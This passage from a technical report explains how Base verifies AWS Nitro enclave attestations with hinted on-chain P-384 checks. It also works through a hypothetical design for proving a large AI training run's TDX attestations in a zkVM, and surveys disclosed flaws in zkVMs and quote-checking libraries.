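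Neither version of the list affects keys that are already in the registry. If the certificate behind a key expires or AWS revokes it, the key can keep signing until someone deregisters it, which Base tells operators to do separately. Jovay's cache of attestation keys has the same limitation. Unlike Jovay, Base has a registrar that automatically removes keys when their machine disappears, but this does not help if the machine with the revoked certificate is still running.

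### Cobalt and the hinted check

On 3 June 2026, six days after Base's stated activation date for Azul, leanthebean proposed replacing the proof with contracts that check P-384 signatures directly. leopoldjoy merged the change on 12 June. The new registration method came into use with the Cobalt upgrade, which went live on 30 September 2026, according to The Block's *Base launches Cobalt upgrade with conditional transactions and new B20 asset functions* (2026). Base lists the migration of the registry, which is on Ethereum, among Cobalt's changes.

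The new contracts avoid calculating the modular inverses that Fusaka made too expensive. The registrar computes each inverse on an ordinary computer and sends it with the transaction as a hint. For every division by a number *b* modulo a prime *m*, the contract only checks that

> b × hint = 1 (mod m)

Finding an inverse takes a long calculation, but the contract can check one supplied as a hint with a multiplication. Since *m* is prime, *b* has only one inverse modulo *m*, so a hint that passes is the value the contract would have calculated itself.

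A small curve shows where the division occurs. Take the points that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 modulo 17. Checking a signature involves doubling and adding points many times, and doubling the point (5, 1) starts with a slope:

> slope = (3x² + 2) ÷ 2y = 77 ÷ 2 = 9 ÷ 2 (mod 17)

The contract needs the inverse of 2. The caller supplies the hint 9, and the contract calculates 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves 1 when divided by 17. The hint passes. The slope is 9 × 9 = 81, or 13 modulo 17, and the doubled point is:

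> x = 13² − 2 × 5 = 159 = 6 (mod 17)
>
> y = 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14 = 3 (mod 17)

The result, (6, 3), is on the curve. Suppose the caller supplies 10 instead. The contract calculates 2 × 10 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17 instead of 1, so it cancels the transaction. Without the check, the slope would have been 9 × 10 = 90, or 5 modulo 17, and the calculation would have continued from (15, 0), which is not on the curve. A caller who could supply unchecked inverses could manipulate the calculation, so the contract has to check every one.

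P-384 works in the same way with 384-bit numbers. It uses two moduli, one for the coordinates of points and one for the multipliers in the signature equation. The hints for one signature take up about 27 kilobytes. The contract reads them in a fixed order and cancels the transaction if any hint is wrong, missing or left over. A fault in the registrar's software can therefore block a registration but cannot make an invalid signature pass.

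### One to five transactions

Hints make the inverses practical, but checking all five signatures still does not fit in one transaction. The registrar therefore submits the certificates one at a time, starting with the one below the root. The contract checks each certificate's signature and stores the certificate in a new cache. The last transaction contains the signed part of the attestation document, its signature and the hints for checking it. The contract then confirms that the cache holds the complete chain, checks the document's signature and registers the key.

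The transaction count for a typical chain comes from Base. The gas figures below are sums of leanthebean's June measurements on Base's test network, and the prices are based on the January gas and ether prices in Espresso's comparison.

| Already in the cache | Transactions | Gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the root | 5 | 41.3 million | $68 |
| The three intermediate certificates | 2 | 20.6 million | $34 |
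| The whole chain | 1 | 13.8 million | $23 |

Enclaves on the same machine share a certificate chain, so a second enclave should need only one transaction while the certificates are valid. A new machine in a zone that Base already uses should need three, because the cache holds the region's and zone's certificates but not the machine's own.

Each certificate takes about 7 million gas and the document takes 13.8 million, probably because the contract must also parse the whole document and hash it with SHA-384. Anyone may submit certificates to the cache, since the contract verifies them, but only the owner or manager may add a key to the registry. If a transaction fails halfway through, the registrar reads the cache and continues from the first missing certificate.

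The new contracts identify a revoked certificate by its issuer and serial number, as AWS's lists do. A hash of the whole certificate would not be safe. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and replacing *s* with *n* − *s*, where *n* is the size of the curve's group, gives another valid signature. Anyone can therefore change a certificate's hash without changing its content, and a list of hashes would miss the altered version. leanthebean's first version had no revocation, and leopoldjoy raised this in the review.

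The registrar also changed its nonce. It now hashes a fixed label, the registry's address and the enclave key's address, so the nonce for a given key is always the same. The nonce ties a document to one registry and one key, and the registrar can recalculate it after a restart. It no longer shows that the document is new; only the signed timestamp does. The 60-minute limit remains, and the registrar checks the document's age before every transaction to avoid paying for certificates whose document is about to expire.

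### What Base gained and gave up

Base says it dropped the proof because registration depended on an outside proving service, and a new key had to wait while that service generated the proof. The hinted flow depends only on Ethereum and Base's own software. In the longest case, it needs five transactions in sequence, which takes at least a minute with Ethereum's 12-second blocks.

Registration also no longer has to trust the zkVM, though Base does not list this as a reason for the change. A flaw like the one that RISC Zero fixed in 2025 could have let someone prove a false attestation. The check no longer relies on a guest program or a program identifier, and the contracts set AWS's root certificate permanently at deployment. Whoever can upgrade the registry can still replace all of this. Base still uses SP1, a zkVM, to prove the chain's execution.

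The largest cost is gas. A registration costs between $23 and $68 at the prices above, whereas Espresso put a proof and its verification at about 53 cents. Base can afford this because it registers a key only when an enclave starts. Base also can no longer verify many attestations with one proof, which the old contract supported.

The contracts now have to parse X.509 certificates and Nitro documents in Solidity, which a guest program previously did in Rust. In a second review, also published as Cantina's *Coinbase*, none of the twenty findings allowed a forged signature to pass. The most serious would have blocked honest users. A Nitro document lists only the registers in use, and an enclave with a signed image commonly reports registers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The parser counted six entries and rejected any register numbered 6 or higher, so it refused genuine documents that included register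 8.

Another finding, about the new cache, was that the contract checked every certificate up to the root for revocation but only the nearest two for expiry. The existing callers always covered the whole chain, so they could not accept an expired certificate, but a future caller that relied on the cache might have missed one. Coinbase corrected both faults.

Cantina also warned about the cache's administrators. Everyone who uses the same contract shares its cache, so a thief with the revoker's key could stop registrations for all of them. The owner can immediately reverse any revocation, including one that AWS had good reason for. Coinbase responded by documenting how to protect the owner and revoker accounts.

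The new design leaves Base exposed to Ethereum's gas rules. The final transaction uses 13.8 million of the 16.8 million gas that Ethereum allows, which leaves about 18% to spare. Another repricing like Fusaka's could push the document check over the limit, and the registrar no longer has a proof to fall back on. In that case, existing keys would continue to sign, but Base could not register a new one until it deployed another verifier.

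## Thousands of training attestations in one proof: a worked design

Base checks one attestation whenever an enclave starts. An auditor of an AI training run has far more to check, because a large run uses many machines for weeks and each machine can issue a quote as often as its operator likes. In principle, a zkVM could check all the quotes and produce one short proof for the auditor.

Several groups have attested parts of a training run, and others have chained records of training steps together, but nobody seems to have compressed a run's quotes into a zero-knowledge proof, and no published work up to December 2026 describes doing so. The run below is therefore hypothetical, though its prices and proving times come from published figures.

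*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) came closest to attesting a whole run. It covers federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains on its own data and sends an update to a central party, which averages the updates and returns the new model. Every step runs in a confidential virtual machine, which signs a record containing hashes of the step's inputs, code and outputs. In tests, four participants trained models of up to 124 million parameters, and attestation cut training throughput by less than 12%. The auditor checks the signatures directly, without a zkVM.

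Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, used a signed hash chain to record every update while training models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. This slowed a 2-billion-parameter run by at most 19%. Their practical system signs the records with an obfuscated program instead of an enclave.

Other precedents are smaller or less specific. Oasis' *Verifiable AI* describes fine-tuning a language model on one server with an AMD enclave and an Nvidia H100. The company 0G says nodes contributing to distributed training on its platform run in enclaves and attest their work. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was made, leaves attestation across several training machines to future work. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving the training arithmetic itself in a zkVM and estimate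 that a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

### Three ways to combine quotes

The guest program can check the collateral once and then verify the quotes in a loop. Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Rust Library*, which works in both RISC Zero and SP1, already verifies single quotes, so a developer would mainly have to write the loop. The zkVM proves a long execution in segments, so many machines can share the work. But the prover needs every quote before it can start, so a loop over a whole training run gives the auditor no proof until the run is over. It is better for the program to record a failed check as one of its results and continue, because aborting at the first bad quote would leave the good ones without a proof.

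Recursion lets a guest program verify other zkVM proofs. An aggregator program reads many earlier proofs with their journals, verifies each proof and writes a combined journal. When Base still registered enclaves by proof, its contract for Nitro attestations had a batch mode of this kind, but the registration function called only the single mode.

In batch mode, Base's contract verified the aggregate proof and then checked that the batch journal identified the approved single-attestation program. Without this check, a forger could submit a batch of valid proofs about their own program. The contract also decoded every embedded journal and applied its usual rules on certificates and age, so gas use still grew with each attestation. The age rule would reject almost every attestation from a long training run, because each had to be recent when the proof arrived.

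**An outside aggregation service** combines proofs from many customers. zkVerify's *TEE verification with Risc Zero* shows how to prove one DCAP check and send the proof to zkVerify, a blockchain that verifies proofs. The customer skips the Groth16 wrap because zkVerify accepts RISC Zero's own proofs. In the sample output, the proof was waiting for aggregation 19 seconds after the service accepted it. Succinct described a similar plan when it announced its prover network. It said combining non-urgent proofs would cut the gas for verifying each one, roughly 200,000, by an order of magnitude.

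These services make unrelated proofs cheaper to verify but do not link them, so an aggregate of 24 hourly attestations does not show that the training in hour 8 continued from hour 7. The trainer's own programs have to check that.

### 128 hosts for 60 days

Suppose a training run uses 128 hosts for 60 days. Each host runs the training code in a TDX virtual machine and issues one quote per hour:

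> 128 hosts × 24 hours × 60 days = 184,320 quotes

Intel's sample SGX quote is 4,594 bytes, and the report inside a TDX quote is 200 bytes longer than the one inside an SGX quote, so 5 kB is a fair estimate for each quote. The whole collection then takes up about 920 MB, most of it repeated certificates. Storing the certificates once and keeping only the 48-byte header, 584-byte report and 64-byte signature of each quote would shrink the collection to about 128 MB.

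Checking each quote independently takes ten signature checks, or 1,843,200 in total. Sharing the certificates and collateral across quotes removes about nine tenths of these checks. The count below assumes that all hosts are the same hardware model, that none changes its patch level or attestation key, and that two sets of 30-day collateral cover the 60 days.

| Signature | Checks |
|---|---|
| Quote header and report | 184,320 |
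| Quoting enclave's report, one per host | 128 |
| PCK certificate, one per host | 128 |
| Root, Platform CA and TCB signing certificates | 3 |
| Root revocation list | 1 |
| TCB info, quoting enclave identity and PCK revocation list, two of each | 6 |
| Total | 184,586 |

A host that installs a patch during the run gets a new PCK, which adds two checks.

The hosts can reduce the number much further by attesting a signing key, as Base's enclaves do, and renewing the attestation only when the collateral changes. Each host then issues one quote on day 0 and one on day 30, which makes 256 quotes for the whole run. In between, the enclave writes an hourly record of its training and adds it to a hash chain:

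> headₜ = H(headₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

Each head depends on every record before it, so nobody can change an old record without changing all later heads. The enclave signs the new head every hour in case the host crashes, but the proof needs only the last signature in each 30-day period. The guest program therefore checks 256 quote signatures, 256 head signatures and the 266 shared signatures from the table, or 778 in all.

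The prices below assume 11.8 million cycles per signature, Bak's count for checking a short certificate chain, and the median Boundless price of $0.04 per billion cycles. The times use Oshitani's range for SP1, about 63 to 930 nanoseconds per cycle on four RTX 4090 graphics cards.

| Design | Signatures | Cycles | Price | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every quote from scratch | 1,843,200 | 21.7 trillion | $870 | 16 to 234 days |
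| Share certificates and collateral | 184,586 | 2.18 trillion | $87 | 38 hours to 23 days |
| Attest keys and chain the records | 778 | 9.2 billion | $0.37 | 10 minutes to 2.4 hours |

These figures are rough. Bak's count includes parsing, so it is probably too high for one signature, and the price and the times come from different zkVMs. The table also leaves out two smaller costs. The Groth16 wrap should add at most 13 cents, since that is what Espresso paid for a complete Nitro proof. Reading the 184,320 hourly records in the guest program would add about 7 cents, at 10,000 cycles per record, mostly for hashing.

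Proving each quote separately and then aggregating the proofs would be wasteful. It would cost about $24,000 at 13 cents per proof, mostly for checking the same certificates repeatedly. A single prover would need 256 days at two minutes per proof, the faster of the times Automata Network gave in 2024.

A sensible compromise for hourly quotes is to prove each day's 3,072 quotes in one loop and combine the 60 daily proofs with an aggregator. Each daily proof repeats the 263 shared checks that apply that day, which raises the total to about 200,000 signature checks, 8% more than a single loop over the whole run. The aggregator must also verify the daily proofs. But the auditor learns about a bad quote within about a day instead of at the end of the run.

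An auditor who can obtain the quotes can check them quickly without a proof. Guo and colleagues generated 162 MB of synthetic records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds, and a four-core virtual machine checked them all in 19 seconds. At the same rate, 184,320 records would take about 35 seconds. A proof is worth producing when the verifier is a smart contract, many parties want to verify the same run, or the trainer does not want to hand over quotes that identify individual servers.

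### One root for 184,320 results

If the guest program wrote 200 bytes to the journal for each quote, the journal would be about 37 MB. An auditor could download that, but it would not fit in an Ethereum transaction. The program can write a Merkle root instead, a 32-byte hash that commits to all the results.

To calculate the root, the program hashes each result, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then the new hashes in pairs, until one is left. Anyone who has a result can later show that it belongs under the root by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level. With eight results, a trainer who wants to show result 3 sends the hash of result 4, the combined hash of results 1 and 2, and the combined hash of results 5 to 8. The verifier calculates:

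> a = H(H(result 3), H(result 4))
>
> b = H(hash of 1–2, a)
>
> root = H(b, hash of 5–8)

If the last value equals the root in the journal, result 3 was in the tree. A membership proof in a tree of eight results needs three hashes, because 2³ = 8. Since 184,320 lies between 2¹⁷ and 2¹⁸, the tree for the run has 18 levels, and a membership proof contains 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. The program fills the 77,824 unused places with a fixed value.

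Each result should have a fixed place in the tree. If the hosts are numbered 0 to 127 and the hours 0 to 1,439, the result for host *h* and hour *t* can go in place 1,440*h* + *t*. Host 37's result for hour 500 then goes in place 53,780, and the verifier can check this place from the order of the hashes in a membership proof. A trainer therefore cannot put two results in one place and choose which one to show.

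In the zkVM design, the guest program checks every quote before it calculates the root, so an auditor opens individual results only to answer later questions, such as which patch level a certain host had on day 12. The root has a different role in systems that rely on sampling. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep-learning experiments, a scientist commits to each epoch's checkpoints with one Merkle root and later keeps only the segments chosen for checking, so the auditor learns nothing directly about the others.

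### A hundred valid quotes and one missing

If a program only checks the quotes it is given, a trainer can easily cheat by leaving one out. Suppose one host trains a model over 101 intervals and issues a quote after each. The training code correctly puts a hash of the data it used into every record. In interval 60, the trainer has the host train on benchmark questions that the model will later be tested on. Quote 60 would reveal this, so the trainer gives the prover only the other 100.

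The guest program finds 100 genuine signatures, 100 approved measurements and 100 records with the approved data. It writes "100 quotes, all valid" to the journal, and the proof verifies. The journal is accurate, but it does not show that there was a 101st quote.

Whether an auditor can detect an omission depends on which quote is missing and what else the records contain.

| Missing quote | What exposes the omission |
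|---|---|
| Interval 60 of 101 | Interval 61 starts from a checkpoint that interval 59 did not produce |
| Interval 101, the last one | The last checkpoint in the proof differs from the released model |
| One of 101 hosts in the same interval | The number of hosts is too low, or the averaged update has an input without a record |
| A separate branch that the trainer abandoned | Nothing in the proof |

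Guo and colleagues describe a missing host in federated learning. If the central party drops one participant's contribution, the remaining records still connect into a complete graph, and every hash matches. An auditor can notice the omission only by comparing the graph with the shape that the agreed procedure should have produced, which requires knowing how many hosts to expect.

The trainer could also train two versions from interval 60 onwards, one with the benchmark questions and one without, and release the better one with a complete set of its own quotes. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) finds the same problem in enclaves that audit source code. A developer can run many audits and present only the favourable certificates, because a certificate does not rule out other audits that failed. Imamura proposes that the party relying on the certificates specify in advance which audits it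 requires. Before a training run, the auditor would specify the hosts, the data and the length of the run.

### What the proof has to assert

To prevent these omissions, the training code should include in each record an identifier for the run, the host's number, the interval's number, hashes of the checkpoint before and after the interval, and hashes of the data. The enclave puts a hash of the record in its quote's report data, or adds the record to its chain. The guest program receives the records as private input, checks them against the signed hashes, and then checks that they fit together.

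Every quote must contain a measurement from a fixed list of approved code and must come from an enclave with the debug flag off. The journal has to include that list or its hash, because a proof that all hosts ran the same code does not show which code they ran.

**Continuity.** Each interval must start from the checkpoint that the previous one produced. Call the hashes *start* and *end*. The guest program then requires:

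> start(0) = hash of the initial weights that the trainer committed to
>
> start(t + 1) = end(t), for t = 0 to 1,438
>
> end(1,439) = hash of the released model

When hosts hold different parts of a model, each host hashes its own part and the guest program combines the hashes. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB, which is 6.3 GB for each of the 128 hosts. Guo and colleagues hashed 1 GB in 687 milliseconds. At that rate, each host would spend between four and five seconds an hour hashing its weights.

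The checkpoint must also cover the optimiser's state, the running averages that training uses to calculate the next update. Liu and Sharma include that state in every record because a trainer could otherwise alter the training undetected by changing only the optimiser's state.

Base imposes a similar rule on checkpoints of its blockchain. Each claim includes a starting state and an ending state. The starting state must come from an accepted earlier claim, and the ending state must be exactly one fixed interval later, so claims cannot skip blocks. Each claim also lists the states at shorter intervals in between, so a challenger can point to the first wrong one without disputing the whole claim.

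*Trusted Compute Units* (Castillo, Heiss et al., 2025) builds continuity checks into execution. Each unit, which can be an enclave or a zkVM program, verifies its predecessor's proof before starting work, so verifying the last output indirectly verifies the whole chain. In a training run, this would catch a broken link immediately, but every host would have to wait for a proof of the previous interval. Checking continuity afterwards lets training continue without waiting for proofs.

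**Completeness.** The guest program must find a record in every cell of the 128 × 1,440 grid, but over 60 days some hosts are likely to fail and be replaced. The code that combines the hosts' updates could therefore list the hosts that contributed in each interval. The guest program would then require a record from each listed host and write every membership change to the journal, so that an auditor could see, for example, that a host disappeared on day 23 and ask why.

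It is also safer to define an interval as a fixed number of training steps than as an hour. A virtual machine usually gets the time of day from outside, so the operator may be able to alter it, but the machine can count its own steps. If the auditor also needs evidence of real time, the enclave can include a recent block hash in its record.

The run identifier stops a trainer from presenting quotes from an earlier run, and the host and interval numbers stop one quote from filling two places. The guest program can also require 128 different machine identifiers in the PCK certificates so that one server can't be counted as several, which matters when the trainer also claims how much computing power the run used. The journal does not need to contain these machine identifiers.

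The trainer commits to a Merkle root of the dataset before training starts, and each record names that root. In Guo and colleagues' system, the storage layer checks each block of data against the tree as the enclave reads it, so changing the dataset between rounds causes either an error or a different root in the next record. Their auditor can also check that an attested filtering program, such as one that removes harmful text, produced the training dataset, using only the two hashes and not the data.

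A dataset root shows which collection the enclave could read, but not which parts the training used. Liu and Sharma therefore hash each batch as well. A verifier with access to the training data can then check whether the run used a given sample.

The commitments are more useful if the trainer publishes them during the run. If the trainer posts each daily proof and its root on a public blockchain and later redoes day 40, everyone can see that a second version replaced the first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a similar order in their design. The auditor signs the end of the trainer's hash chain before revealing the random number that decides which steps the trainer must prove, so the trainer cannot adjust those steps after learning which ones were chosen.

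They also point out that if only the trainer produces the records, it could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. They would therefore have a device on the network record the traffic between machines. In the enclave design, the quotes provide the independent evidence, because the approved code calculates the hashes and the hardware attests to that code.

Neither arrangement rules out a second run that the trainer kept off the record. Continuity shows that nothing outside the records changed the released weights, but not what else the trainer did with the same hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests taking snapshots of individual chips' memory and proving that the declared training is the only feasible explanation for them. Records of a run that the chips had not performed could not pass that test,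 but the test needs evidence from the chips themselves, which a CPU's quotes do not contain.

### The GPUs and the running program

GPUs do most of the arithmetic in a large training run, but a TDX quote describes only a virtual machine on the host's CPU. Intel says the CPU's and GPU's enclaves are independent and that a customer has needed two attestation services to verify both. A host's quote can therefore be valid even though its GPU runs without any protection, in which case the operator could alter the gradients the GPU returns.

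The approved training code can close this gap by requesting each GPU's attestation report, verifying it and adding the result to its record before sending that GPU any work. The CPU's quote then covers the GPU indirectly, because the measurement identifies code that uses only attested GPUs. The auditor has to trust Nvidia's certificates as well as Intel's. With eight GPUs per host, there would be 1,024 reports each time the run checked its GPUs. Nvidia's reports use P-384 signatures, which take many cycles to verify in a zkVM, so they are better verified inside the enclaves and left out of the proof.

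Older GPUs cannot produce such reports. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design for these GPUs, in which the CPU enclave keeps the model and the optimiser's state, and an untrusted GPU calculates the gradients. The enclave recalculates a random sample to check the GPU's work. If it recalculates 1% of the results, it has a 99.3% chance of catching at least one of 500 false ones, but only a 1% chance of catching a single false one. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale tampering but gives little protection if one bad update can do harm.

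Another gap is that existing systems attest only a snapshot of the enclave's initial configuration, as Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a machine-learning library after the virtual machine starts and changes the weights in memory, the measurement stays the same. Over 60 days, a host could issue 1,440 quotes with an approved measurement while running altered code for most of that time.

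Their own system routes the program's memory writes and indirect function calls through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor records whether the requested operation ran without a violation and includes the result in the attestation. They tested it on requests to small classifiers, where it increased the time per request by 7% for decision trees and by 113% for a simple neural network. A training run on thousands of GPUs is a very different workload, so these figures are a poor guide to how much monitoring would slow it down.

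Hourly quotes add less evidence than their number suggests, because each repeats the same starting measurement. They show that the enclave still existed and which patch level the host had, but an attested key with a hash chain records the training just as well with a fraction of the work. The main argument for more frequent attestation is that an attacker who steals a key from the enclave's memory can sign false records until the next renewal. Guo and colleagues keep such keys out of software by having a separate security processor sign every record, so an attacker who reads the enclave's memory still cannot forge one.

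Hourly quotes would give less protection on Intel machines, because an attacker who can read enclave memory may also be able to steal the quoting enclave's key. The extra $87 is easier to justify on hardware that keeps its signing key in a separate processor, as AMD's does, but the guest program would then have to check AMD's reports instead of DCAP quotes.

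## What an auditor must trust and what to keep

Suppose two auditors examine the same training run. Quinn receives all the quotes, downloads Intel's collateral and checks the quotes with a library on an ordinary computer. Priya receives one proof and its journal. If nothing has gone wrong, both can conclude that approved code ran on every host in every interval, but they rely on different things.

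| What could be wrong | Quinn, with the quotes | Priya, with the proof | Effect of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's root key | Trusts it | Trusts it | None |
| The hardware, and whoever can open the servers | Trusts both | Trusts both | None |
| The checker's code | Picks a library and can run a second one | Depends on the guest program that the developer ran | Less control |
| The clock | Uses Quinn's own | Compares Priya's own with the window in the journal | None, if the journal has a window |
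| The choice of collateral | Downloads it from Intel | Checks the developer's choice through the edition number | Less control |
| The zkVM's soundness | Not needed | Trusts it | Added |
| The Groth16 setup | Not needed | Trusts it if the proof is wrapped | Added, avoidable |
| The match between source code and program identifier | Not needed | Has to rebuild the program | Added |
| Whoever can change the accepted identifiers | Not needed | Trusts them if a contract verifies the proof | Added, avoidable |

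Priya relies on everything on Quinn's list and on up to four more items that exist only because of the proof. However, the proof means she does not have to trust whoever ran the checker, as she would if she relied on a third party's report of the check. Microsoft runs such a service for its cloud, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls it a proprietary black box whose signature users have to trust.

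Priya can avoid two of the four added items. If she verifies the proof with her own software and writes the expected program identifier into her procedure, no contract owner can change that identifier. If she asks for the proof without the Groth16 wrap, she no longer depends on the Groth16 setup, and a laptop can easily handle the larger file.

The auditor still has to check that the program's identifier matches its source code. As with an enclave's measurement, she must compile the published code herself, with the same tools as the developer, and compare the identifiers. If the compiler adds a file path or a date to the program, the identifiers will differ, and she cannot tell that harmless difference from one caused by a change to the checker.

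### A smaller benefit for the auditor's computer

Quinn's computer has to parse files that the audited party supplied. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a risk for every attestation verifier. Verifiers often link large C and C++ libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate-parsing faults have let attackers run their own code. Priya's computer reads only a proof and a journal in a format she knows, so a malicious quote cannot reach it.

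The protection covers Priya's computer, but a parsing error in the guest program can still give her a wrong verdict. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also distinguish code that can compromise the verifier's machine from code that can only produce a false result.

Their own system protects the machine without a zkVM by running each platform's checker in a WebAssembly sandbox. It reports the checker's hash with the result, so the recipient can decide whether to trust that checker, as Priya does with the program identifier. For AMD's reports, the sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds when the host accelerated the cryptography. Quinn could use the same method.

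### How far "trustless" goes

Phala presented its RISC Zero verifier as a way to "Make Attestation Trustless", arguing that anyone can host Intel's collateral, so fetching it requires no trust in Intel, and that the verification does not rely on a central authority. datachainlab makes a narrower claim for zkDCAP, that it requires "trust only in Intel's Root CA certificate".

Phala's first reason is correct about how the files are delivered, but Intel still decides what they contain and which machines to certify. An Intel mistake or a government order could therefore make a fake machine look genuine.

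The second reason holds for the computer that produced the proof, which nobody has to trust, but not for the software. Phala's users depend on RISC Zero's prover and verifier, Phala's checker, and a Groth16 setup that Phala does not mention.

datachainlab's claim leaves out the same software and the hardware as well. Intel's root certificate shows that Intel certified a machine's key, but not that the key is still inside the machine. "Publicly verifiable" would describe these systems better than "trustless". Anyone can repeat the verification, and the result is sound as long as every item in Priya's column holds. Several of them have failed since the start of 2025.

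### Flaws in the zkVMs

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the developers of RISC Zero and SP1 disclosed at least seven flaws that could have let a dishonest prover misrepresent an execution.

| Disclosed | Software | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | SP1 version 3 | The verifier did not check the prover's claim about which circuit table was which | The verifier compares the tables' names |
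| Early 2025 | SP1 version 3 | Parts of the recursive verifier did not check that the program had finished | SP1 Turbo added the check |
| Early 2025 | Plonky3, a library in SP1 | The verifier drew a random number before the prover had committed to the values it was meant to test | The verifier hashes those values first |
| June 2025 | RISC Zero 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 | Missing constraint for instructions that use three registers | Version 2.1.0 |
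| August 2025 | RISC Zero | Missing constraint in division | Corrected circuit |
| October 2025 | RISC Zero guest programs | The prover's computer could write anywhere in the guest's memory | Rebuild every guest with version 2.3.2 or 3.0.3 |
| April 2026 | SP1 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 | The recursive verifier did not compare two descriptions of the same table | Version 6.1.0 |

HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* illustrates the June 2025 flaw with a program that calculates the remainder of 7 divided by 5. The correct answer is 2, but a dishonest prover could obtain a valid proof that it is 0. According to GitHub's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025), the circuit let a prover treat the first operand as the second, which changes the calculation to 5 divided by 5. GitHub rated the severity low, at 2.7 out of 10, while HackenProof called it a complete compromise of soundness. HackenProof's view is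 the better guide for an auditor, since Priya has no other evidence that the checker's output is correct. Two months later, GitHub's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) disclosed a similar fault in the division circuit.

In *SP1 Security Update*, Guibas describes the three flaws from early 2025. The one about unfinished programs matters most for a quote checker. SP1 compares the journal with its hash just before the program halts, so a proof of a run that stopped earlier could carry a false journal. The final proofs that SP1 made for blockchains included the missing check, but a similar attack worked on proofs that verify other proofs, the kind an aggregator uses to combine daily results. Two outside firms had audited the code behind another of the flaws, in the circuit tables, without noticing it.

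Recursion was again the weak point in April 2026. GitHub's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) explains that a prover could describe a table one way when committing to it and another way when evaluating it. SP1's ordinary verifier derives both descriptions from the same data and was not vulnerable. Nobody has demonstrated a full forgery, but SP1's developers did not regard that as a defence. An auditor who skips recursion and checks the underlying proofs directly would avoid this flaw, but the table-order flaw of 2025 affected only direct checks, and the proofs grow with the length of the program.

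The October 2025 flaw was in the library that a RISC Zero guest program uses to read its input. According to GitHub's *risc0 vulnerable to arbitrary code execution in guest via memory safety failure* (2025), the prover's computer could respond to a request for input by overwriting the guest's memory and making it run other code. A quote checker could then have written "UpToDate" to its journal without checking anything.

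Freezing a selector, the usual emergency measure, does not stop proofs from vulnerable guest programs, because the proof system was sound. RISC Zero disabled its own verifier for aggregated proofs, which relied on a vulnerable guest program, but everyone else had to rebuild their programs and replace the identifiers they accepted. Old proofs still verify, and an auditor can recognise the problem only by knowing which library version produced the program's identifier.

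Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the code, reduces some of these risks. Succinct and the research firm Nethermind used it on the circuits for 62 RISC-V instructions in SP1. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that their theorems prove that a table row satisfying its constraints describes one correctly executed instruction. The theorems do not cover how the rows fit together, whether memory stays consistent between steps, or the recursion circuit where the April flaw was.

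Gunton also ran the standard RISC-V tests, of which SP1 passed 62 out of 64, and found an error in a verified instruction. The instruction jumps to a calculated address, and SP1 omitted a rounding step from it. The theorem about the instruction assumed that the address was already a multiple of four, so it did not cover the cases where the omission mattered. The error blocks proofs of some legal programs but does not seem to allow false ones.

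Testing continues to find errors of this kind. In 2026 the security firm zkSecurity automatically generated large numbers of test programs and, according to its *Introducing zkvmBlast*, found seven completeness and correctness bugs across SP1, Pico and a third zkVM, OpenVM. The campaign also reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero.

Flaws in a zkVM affect existing records as well as live systems. Suppose a training run began on 1 April 2026 and its developer proved each day's quotes with SP1 6.0.2. When GitHub published the recursion flaw on 14 April, the developer would have had 13 proofs that an informed auditor could no longer rely on. The developer could have regenerated them with version 6.1.0, for about $20 at the worked run's prices, but only if it had kept the quotes.

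### Flaws in the quote checkers

Errors in the checking software affect both auditors, since Priya's guest program is a checking library compiled for a zkVM.

The worst recent flaw was in dcap-qvl, Phala's Rust library for verifying quotes. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 0.3.9 downloaded Intel's quoting enclave identity but did not verify its signature or check the quoting enclave's report against it. An attacker could therefore write their own quoting enclave, supply a false identity file that approved it, and sign quotes with any measurement. A zkVM could then have produced a valid proof that the library accepted those quotes.

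Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) credits the discovery to Rahul Saxena of Bluethroat Labs, who reported it in January 2026. Phala made the check mandatory and found no sign that anyone had exploited the gap. Its verifier had also reported a machine's TCB status without rejecting outdated or revoked platforms, so a user who looked only at the "is_valid" field could have accepted them. Phala now enforces the status by default and has deprecated that field.

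zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, which examined Phala's wider system, left dcap-qvl outside its scope and recommended a separate audit of it. The firm nevertheless reported that the library lacked revocation checks. When Priya reads that a proof system "has been audited", she therefore has to find out whether the auditors examined the quote checker itself.

Intel's own library has had faults too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in versions 1.20 to 1.24 that could cause an "integrity failure in measurement", rated 8.9 out of 10. Version 1.25 fixes it. Version 1.24 had corrected the missing security advisories, so users who updated to it for that fix still had the more serious flaw. Intel did not explain which check failed, so developers of Rust checkers that follow Intel's logic cannot tell from the advisory whether they copied the mistake.

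Quinn can respond to a disclosure like this within minutes by installing the repaired library and rerunning it on the stored quotes. Quinn could also run two independent libraries from the start, with little extra effort, and investigate any quote on which they disagree. Priya has to wait for the developer to build a new guest program, publish its identifier and make a new proof, and then has to rebuild the program to confirm the identifier.

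### Genuine signatures on false quotes

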